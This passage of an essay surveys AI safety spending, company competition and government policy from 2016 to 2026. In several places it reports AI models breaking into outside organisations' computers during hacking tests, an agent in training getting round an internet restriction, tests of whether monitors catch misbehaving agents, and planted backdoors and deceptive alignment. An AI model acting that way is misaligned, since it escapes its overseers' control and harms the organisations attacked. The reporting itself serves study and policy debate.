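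The firms also worked together through the Partnership on AI, a charity that Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft set up in 2016. Apple joined soon afterwards, and Baidu became the first Chinese member in 2018. Most members were charities and universities, including FHI. The partnership had no power over its members, and mainly discussed existing systems and published advice on them. For example, a 2019 report described serious shortcomings in the software that American courts used to predict reoffending.

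But the partnership also did a little safety work in the narrow sense. In December 2019 its researchers released SafeLife, a set of simulated worlds for testing whether a system can reach its goal without damaging things around it, the same problem as the office robot and the vase. The large firms had therefore paid for a small amount of AI alignment research, though through a charity and not in their own laboratories.

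### Competition and the reasons to make AI safe

Baum worried that corporate projects would put profit ahead of safety and the public interest. The projects' stated goals are little help in judging whether they would. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 45 AGI projects at for-profit companies, but only three projects of any kind gave profit as a goal, and three companies explicitly rejected it.

A better reason for the worry is that companies risk more by delaying when rivals are close. Six months of testing would use up a three-month lead but not a three-year one. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at FHI found in a 2016 analysis of such a race that the risk of disaster rises when the competitors are similarly capable. In 2020 most AGI projects were far smaller than the leaders, which was reassuring, but OpenAI and DeepMind were both in the top group. Competition would also get stronger if partial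 progress towards AGI became profitable, because companies could then fund the next step from sales.

People usually reply that firms have their own reasons to make products safe, as in Garfinkel's example of the cleaning robot. A firm that sells faulty systems loses customers, pays damages and attracts regulators. This argument is strong for faults that customers notice and can blame on the product.

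A firm's financial incentive to prevent harm is weaker for a rare disaster that mostly hurts other people. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion is about to release a system with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage to the world is $100 billion, but the firm can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is $1 billion. Its owners would gain nothing by paying more than that to remove the risk. A careful founder might pay more anyway, but competitors might not do the same.

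Some harms may also look like success while they are happening. Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a future in which AI systems keep getting better at meeting measurable targets, such as profits or reported satisfaction, while people slowly lose the ability to get what they really want. This could happen without any single product being faulty, so customers would have no reason to reject the products.

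Jack Clark of OpenAI and the law professor Gillian Hadfield accepted that companies need outside pressure. They suggested that governments specify the results they wanted and license private regulators to compete at achieving them. Private regulators could change detailed rules faster than a government could. The donor doubted that this would help with AGI, because the government's goals and measurements might be out of date by the time they were needed.

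### Promises, break-ins and pauses

By 2026 the first premise was clearly no longer true of the leading companies. In 2021, Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, partly to put more emphasis on safety. In 2023 Anthropic introduced a "responsible scaling policy", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks. Each lists dangerous abilities, such as substantial help with making biological weapons, and the safeguards the company should have in place when a model reaches them. Anthropic at first promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

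Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, blamed competitive pressure. A serious argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may give the lead to a less careful one. But the remaining commitment applied mainly when the company was well ahead, which is when pausing would do it the least harm. This is an example of the third premise, from the company that had most emphasized its safety record.

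That summer several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main cases:

| Date of disclosure | Company | What its models did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face, an AI company, using stolen credentials and an unknown flaw in its servers |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Broke into three organisations, as staff found by reviewing 141,000 test runs |
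| 5 August | Meta | Broke into one company after a wrongly configured test gave the model internet access |
| 18 September | Google | Broke into three companies in May by guessing or finding passwords |

All of these incidents happened while the companies or their contractors were testing how well the models could hack. The tests were part of the companies' safety work, but the people running them failed to contain the models.

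OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and put its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. On 28 September it also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers had raised safety concerns. By December a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was already in use, according to *AI #197*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter.

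Anthropic had been asking for a general slowdown since the summer. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reported in June that the company wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause, as its Claude models were writing 80% of its code. In September, Anthropic's chief executive blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" that made the risks worse, and called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026).

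Two months later, Anthropic itself delayed training its next model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's statement that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training from November to January. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. The delay was at least six weeks, in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei added that no incident had prompted it.

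How much a six-week delay matters depends on how fast the company is moving. Before the announcement, METR, a charity in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if Anthropic had stopped completely for six weeks, it would still have made nearly 1.8 times as much progress that year as the year before.

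The delay is still evidence against the strongest form of the third premise, that no competitive company will ever give up time for safety. Investors did not punish Anthropic for it either. The company had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. One day's price is weak evidence, since other news may have moved it, but it does not suggest that shareholders thought the company was giving up its lead.

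Amodei thinks competition can even help, through what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he has asked people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them. He claims that companies that hear this a few times nearly always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this approach works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

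Critics see that admission as the main problem. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic draws its rivals into both a race towards better practices and a race towards superintelligence. This is a bad trade-off if the best practices are still far from good enough. He also suspected that job applicants name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters in recruiting. Amodei does not say how many practices have spread this way, so it is hard to tell how strong the effect is.

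Some people in the industry have also spent money to prevent regulation. In 2025 the political fund Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That is about as much as the main funders gave to AI safety in all of 2024. By October 2026 the fund was struggling. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it had received no new donations in the previous quarter, while funds supporting AI safety had become a major force in the elections.

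### How much effort goes to safety, and who can check

Anthropic has published one of the few figures for how much of a company's effort goes to safety. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 (reported in EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The estimate covers only one week at one company, which decided for itself what to count. Computing is also an imperfect measure of effort, since a researcher can spend months thinking about alignment while using very little of it.

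Counting people gives an even lower figure for OpenAI. In 2025, about 15 of its roughly 3,000 employees, or 0.5%, were technical safety researchers. In 2019, when it had about 100 staff, even five safety researchers would have been 5%. The comparison exaggerates the fall, because a company with products to sell employs many people who do no research. The count also excludes staff who work on preventing misuse. Still, the second premise looks at least as true now as it was in 2019.

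Since the February change, Anthropic seems to have moved in the other direction. A reader of Amodei's second essay, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may be a bigger sacrifice than the six weeks. Outsiders can't easily tell how many have moved or what they now work on.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes figures that would better track how far AI is taking over AI research, including how researchers spend their time and whether safety progress is keeping up with capabilities. For now, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Google, for example, disclosed its May break-ins four months later, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

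Outsiders have somewhat more access than they did in 2019. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to estimate the company's pace. METR also tested whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch its own agents misbehaving, and thezvi concluded in *AI #192* that the result showed there was more work to do. Anthropic has begun to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts with much the same access as employees, and OpenAI has announced it will allow them in some form. Anthropic also had to publish a prospectus for its share sale, which let readers compare what it told investors with what it said elsewhere.

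Much of this access still depends on the companies' consent. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Staff who might warn the public can lose their jobs, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers was in the news in October 2026. A few American states now require companies to publish their safety practices, but Anthropic argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough. Amodei wants the law to require companies to accept embedded evaluators.

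## What governments did, and whether they stayed out

In 2019 no government required AI companies to admit outside evaluators or to publish how they managed catastrophic risks. But the US government did some related work, although many people in the self-described AI safety field believed that governments were hardly involved. One American defence agency probably spent more that year on making AI systems dependable than the whole field spent on AI safety, and a US research plan discussed machines that might rewrite their own software.

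### Why a government might neglect the risk

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated about a one-in-ten chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years from AI that does not share human goals, higher than for any other single risk. He thought states had barely begun to take such risks seriously. For example, he noted that the treaty banning biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

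Allan Dafoe, who led the Centre for the Governance of AI, worried in his 2018 research agenda that states and companies racing for an advantage would cut corners on safety. Early in 2019, 80,000 Hours urged Americans to build expertise for government work on AI because it thought few people concerned about the long term had it. CSER's policy reports described national governments as struggling to understand extreme risks of any kind, let alone plan for them.

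Ord's main explanation came from economics. Protection from extinction is a public good, which means that everyone benefits from it, including people who paid nothing, and that one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. A country that pays for AI safety research protects every other country too, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Future generations would gain the most, but they can't vote or contribute. Leaving them aside, a country that thinks only of itself will pay for a safety programme alone if:

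**its share of the benefit × total benefit > cost of the programme**

If a programme costs $10 billion and prevents $100 billion of expected harm, a country that would suffer 5% of the harm gains $5 billion, so it loses if it pays for the programme alone. A country that would suffer 25% gains $25 billion and should pay even if nobody else does. The argument that a country should not pay because others get most of the benefit is therefore weaker for the United States, which had most of the leading AI companies, than for a small country.

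The whole self-described AI safety field cost at most about $30 million in 2019, which weakens the case for governments staying out. American regulators commonly count preventing one death as worth about $10 million, so $30 million would have been worth spending to prevent three expected deaths. In a country of 330 million people, that is the same as lowering the chance of everyone dying by about one in 110 million. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley later argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no special weight for future people, justifies much more spending against catastrophes than governments undertake.

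So the public-good explanation can't be the main reason rich governments spent so little. Officials must have thought that the risk was extremely small, that it was too far off to matter yet, or that nobody knew how to reduce it. Experts disagreed enough to support any of these views. In a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that very advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Respondents from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74, and few elected politicians will spend much on a problem that may be that far away.

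In October 2016, the Obama White House considered worries about superintelligent machines in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and concluded that they should have little effect on current policy. Its advisers thought the best preparation was to deal with the safety, security and privacy problems people could already see, while funding some longer-term research. Many AI researchers at the time would have agreed.

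People still disagree about why AI safety was neglected. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, argues that AI companies keep the profits while the harms fall on everyone else, and that governments lack the resources to restrain them. A reader replied that an existential catastrophe would also kill the developers, so they have no selfish reason to race towards one if they understand the danger. On this view, the main problem is that people don't know what AI will do. More research would suit that problem, whereas a tax or regulation would suit the one Founders Pledge describes.

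The reader's point seems stronger for governments than for companies, because governments answer for the whole country, while a company's possible losses are limited. If ignorance was the obstacle in 2019, governments mainly needed their own staff who could test advanced AI systems and judge their developers' claims.

### The American record

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 11 February 2019. Its main purpose was to keep the United States ahead of other countries. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), directed the heads of research agencies to treat AI as a priority and to budget whatever amount was "appropriate". It gave no figure, and everything in it depended on the money Congress made available. A day after the signing, the American Action Forum's *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial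 Intelligence?* (2019) noted that the level of research spending was still unsettled.

The order bound only federal agencies. *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence (EO 13859)* (2019), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classes it as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. On regulation, the order asked officials to consider how to reduce barriers to the use of AI while protecting civil liberties, privacy and security. It addressed safety mostly through technical standards, giving the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards for industry, 180 days to plan how the government would help develop standards for reliable, robust and trustworthy systems. The order did not mention AGI or catastrophic risk.

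A research plan that followed in June went much further. NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research on computing, presents it alongside the executive order in *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019). One of its eight strategies was to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. Officials wrote that researchers now understood better how an attacker could fool a system, corrupt its training data or extract private information from it, but that solutions "remain elusive". They also noted that the goals programmed into a system may not match what its programmers intended, a problem familiar from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

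The plan even had a short passage on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It accepted that AI systems might eventually improve themselves by making large changes to their own software, and called for research on four defences:

- Designs that check whether a system still behaves as its makers originally intended.
- Ways to confine a system while people are evaluating it.
- Value learning.
- Goals that provably survive when the system modifies itself.

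Much of this list resembles the research aims of MIRI and CHAI. The passage came from the plan's 2016 edition, though, and the 2019 update added nothing to it. The recent government work that the update listed under its safety strategy all concerned driverless cars, attacks on AI systems or the military's general commitment to AI safety. The plan had no budget of its own, so agencies could ignore the passage without losing funding.

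The money was in the agencies' own programmes. DARPA, the US military's agency for ambitious research, had two that dealt directly with safety in the broad sense. Assured Autonomy looked for ways to guarantee that a system which keeps learning will stay within safe limits. For 2020 its researchers planned monitors that would detect when conditions had drifted away from those in training, the same problem as the office robot that becomes dangerous on a factory floor. Explainable AI was meant to produce models that people could interpret, and ways to explain a model's output to its users. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) gives their budgets:

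| Budget in millions of dollars | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | 15.70 | 17.52 | 25.55 |
| Explainable AI | 17.45 | 18.83 | 26.05 |
| Both programmes | 33.15 | 36.35 | 51.60 |
| DARPA's applied research on AI and human–machine teams | 69.20 | 96.86 | 161.17 |

The two programmes received $36.35 million in the 2019 financial year, more than the $15 million to $30 million that the self-described field probably spent and over five times AI Impacts' total for 2016. Their combined budget rose every year, but their share of the larger project in the last row fell from 48% to 32% because DARPA expanded its other AI research faster.

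How much this weakens the claim that AI safety was neglected depends on the discount Leech and Shlegeris argued about. Even if all of DARPA's work was relevant to AGI, Leech's 80% discount would make it equivalent to $7.3 million of explicit safety work, which is still more than MIRI spent that year. The 93% discount implied by Shlegeris's guess would make it $2.5 million. The radiology specialist who criticised explainability research would presumably apply an even larger discount.

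Other American programmes focused on attackers. DARPA (2019) announced GARD, a programme to defend machine learning against deception, and planned to begin with image recognition before moving on to video, audio and systems that combine several sensors. The intelligence agencies, through IARPA, had started two related programmes two months earlier. SAILS was meant to stop attackers from extracting training data from a finished model. TrojAI looked for hidden behaviours that an attacker had planted during training. For example, an image classifier might read every stop sign correctly unless the sign has a yellow sticker on it.

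The problem TrojAI addresses is close to deceptive alignment, in which a system also behaves well in training and differently later. But in deceptive alignment nobody plants the behaviour, so an investigator would not know what kind of trigger to look for.

The US government funded some safety-related work as part of its broader spending on AI. DARPA's *AI Next* campaign, announced in 2018, put more than $2 billion over several years into about 50 new and existing programmes. Its aims included robustness and security, as well as faster processing of security clearances. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's university research, requested nearly $500 million for AI in 2020. In August 2020 it announced the first of its national AI institutes, at about $20 million each over five years. One was for trustworthy AI in weather and climate forecasting.

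Federal regulators relied on companies' cooperation even for driverless cars, which had already killed people. The Department of Transportation published guidance in October 2018, and 14 companies had released voluntary assessments of their own safety by May 2019.

Congress had also set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle as well as Jason Matheny of CSET. In their *Interim Report* (2019), the commissioners set AGI aside "in the near term" in favour of narrower systems that already existed.

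They gave some attention to catastrophe, writing that AI could have outcomes ranging from benign to "existentially threatening", that some countries might rush unsafe systems into use, and that several AI systems interacting could produce catastrophic results. They also reported that some technologists wanted the United States to slow down or give up military AI. But they feared that debate would paralyse development, and thought there was an ethical duty to bring safe, reliable systems into use faster. They were not yet ready to put dollar figures on their priorities.

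A few safety groups tried to influence the commission. In October 2020, GCRI, FLI and CHAI (2020) praised its special projects on the use of AI in the pandemic and urged it to include infectious disease and other "non-traditional" security concerns in its main work and final report. The request was modest and framed in terms of national security, the commission's own subject.

### Principles in Europe, Britain and China

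Outside the United States, governments mostly issued principles in 2019. In April, a group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. It set out seven requirements, including human oversight and technical robustness, but companies did not have to follow them. The experts disagreed about how to treat long-term risks, and the final text reflects this. It recommends keeping such risks in mind in case of unlikely but extreme events, but mentions AGI and superintelligence only in a footnote, which adds that many people consider them unrealistic.

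In May 2019 forty-two countries adopted the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. They were the first AI principles agreed between governments. Under the principles, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their working lives, and should not pose unreasonable safety risks, even under foreseeable misuse. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. Neither set was legally binding or mentioned AGI.

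Britain preferred to set up new institutions. By mid-2019 it had an Office for Artificial Intelligence inside government, an AI Council of outside advisers, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had £9 million and began by studying online targeting and biased algorithms. The centre could advise but had no power over companies. Dominic Cummings, who became the prime minister's chief adviser that July, had written about AGI safety on his blog a few months before. No programme on the subject followed that year, and it was September 2021 before the government stated, in its national AI strategy, that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously.

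The clearest references to advanced AI came from China. In May 2019 a state-backed research academy in Beijing, together with leading universities and companies, published principles that encouraged continuous research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. In June a committee under the science ministry published national principles for AI governance that called for continuing research on the risks of more advanced AI, so that AI would always develop in ways that benefit society.

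The national principles also included a request for developers to respect privacy, but they had no budget and no means of enforcement. The American commissioners devoted part of their report to China's use of AI to track its citizens and identify minorities.

| Measure | Binding | Money attached | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | On federal agencies only | No amount given | No mention |
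| US research plan | No | None of its own | A passage on self-improving systems |
| DARPA's two safety programmes | No rules for companies | $36.35 million in 2019 | No mention in the budget |
| US security commission's interim report | No | None proposed yet | AGI set aside for the near term |
| EU ethics guidelines | No | None | A footnote |
| OECD principles | No | None | No mention |
| UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | No | £9 million | Not among its first projects |
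| China's national principles | No | None | A call for research |

Governments had therefore done something about AI safety under any broad definition, though few of their rules were binding. Since 2018, European data protection law had restricted important decisions about people made wholly by machines, and in May 2019 San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition. Neither rule was aimed at advanced AI. California's legislature had come closest to addressing it in 2018, when it endorsed principles from an FLI conference, including one on strict control of self-improving systems, but the resolution created no duties.

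Governments seem to have done almost no work on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, though some public money reached the subject through ordinary academic competitions. Nick Bostrom at FHI, for example, had won a European Research Council grant to study decisions about catastrophic threats. But none of the official programmes and documents in the table assigned money to the problem, even though the American plan described it.

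### Whether to press for policy before experts agreed

Some people in the field thought this was a good thing. The donor who reviewed AI safety research each year argued in 2019 that pressing for policy too early could do harm by delaying agreement among leading AI researchers that there was a problem. Governments usually make technical policy with outside experts, he wrote, so nothing useful would pass until those researchers agreed.

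He worried that researchers would come to see the safety field as an opponent. They might lump it in with the campaigns against genetically modified food, and opinion could split into two camps, as it had over climate change. Researchers who regarded safety law as a nuisance would then be harder to persuade to take extra care voluntarily, and the law itself might not work. The only case he could think of in which scientists were fairly content with strict safety rules was nuclear power, where many of the people who first raised the alarm were scientists themselves. He concluded that campaigns aimed at the general public probably did more harm than good.

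AI Impacts observed in 2017 that safety organisations did little focused public outreach, mainly because they were afraid of presenting the subject badly, but suggested that somebody might try to fill the gap. It also found that many newcomers were moving into near-term policy, though they had not yet produced much, and that almost nobody was studying the medium term.

The usual reply is that institutions take a long time to build, and the European Union is a good example. It appointed its expert group in 2018, proposed a law in 2021, adopted it in 2024, and gained the power to enforce its rules for the most capable models only in August 2026. If it had started in 2023 and moved at the same speed, enforcement would have begun in 2031.

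The original proposal did not cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and could do so quickly because a bill was already before them. An early policy can therefore help even if its drafters don't foresee how the technology will develop.

Later events also partly supported the donor's view. In May 2023 several of the best-known AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About a week later, Britain announced the first international summit on AI safety. Officials had already been planning something similar, but ministers found it much easier to act once prominent experts had spoken.

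In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. The bill divided prominent AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, supported it, while Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, equally famous in the field, opposed it. The governor vetoed the bill but signed a milder law on the same subject a year later.

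The donor's objection applies best to public campaigns and to attempts to regulate research. Most of the safety groups' policy work around 2019 was quieter, such as comments to the American commission and CSER's advice to parliament. This work seems unlikely to have turned AI researchers against them. It also gave a few people experience of government before governments were looking for such people.

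### Summits, institutes and laws

Government attention to severe AI risks grew quickly after 2022. In 2019 the American commission had mentioned catastrophic outcomes mainly in passing. At Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not commit them to any specific action.

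Britain and the United States also announced government institutes to test advanced models. Britain's began with £100 million and by 2025 had about £66 million (roughly $88 million) a year, three to six times what the whole self-described AI safety field spent in 2019. Congress gave the much smaller American institute about $10 million for 2024, and Canada promised C$50 million over five years for its own. These institutes filled much of the gap in expertise. Britain's could hire people who had worked at the leading companies, and it tests models before release, but it depends on the companies for access.

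The public-good explanation does not easily account for Britain's spending. Britain has less than 1% of the world's people, and most of the companies whose models it tests are American, so on a simple reading of the theory it should have waited for the United States to pay. Perhaps ministers expected other benefits that would go to Britain alone, such as influence abroad and being an attractive place for AI companies to work. The theory better fits the many countries that signed the declaration and then spent little or nothing.

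American policy has been less steady. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report safety tests of the largest new models to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and that June his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government's research plan had changed less. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (AGORA, 2023) reaffirmed the government's eight strategies from 2019, including the one on safety, and added a ninth on international collaboration.

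The European Union went furthest with binding rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, test their models against misuse, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

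The companies helped write a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. It covers the loss of human control over a model, which the experts of 2019 had mentioned only in a footnote. But the EU has relaxed other parts of the act. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that duties for "high-risk" uses, such as AI in hiring, will now begin in December 2027 or August 2028.

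In the United States, the states acted before the federal government. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing whistleblowers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include a model escaping its developer's control. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

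These laws partly close the largest gap of 2019, because some companies now have legal duties that specifically concern catastrophe. Those duties are mostly about disclosure, so a developer in California that publishes a poor safety plan and follows it has probably met the law's main requirement. Fines of at most $1 million per violation are tiny for companies that raise tens of billions of dollars. The European rules are stronger as written, but the Commission has not had its powers long enough to show how it will use them.

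China has binding rules as well. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public there have had to pass a security assessment if their service could influence public opinion. Much of the assessment concerns political content. Official Chinese guidance on AI safety also discusses the loss of human control, but that part is still only advice, as it was in 2019.

The US federal government still relies on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A few days later he chose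 Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*, October 2026).

The accord includes requests of companies, which the executive order of 2019 did not. An outside auditor could be valuable if the companies let it see their most capable models before release. But a company that dislikes an auditor's findings can leave the accord without legal penalty.

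International rules have advanced least. Ord and Dafoe were most concerned about rivalry between states, and there is still no treaty that limits how powerful an AI system a country may build. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments did agree that month to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks. A warning about an accident is useful to both sides, so it is much easier to agree on than a limit that each side would have to trust the other to keep.
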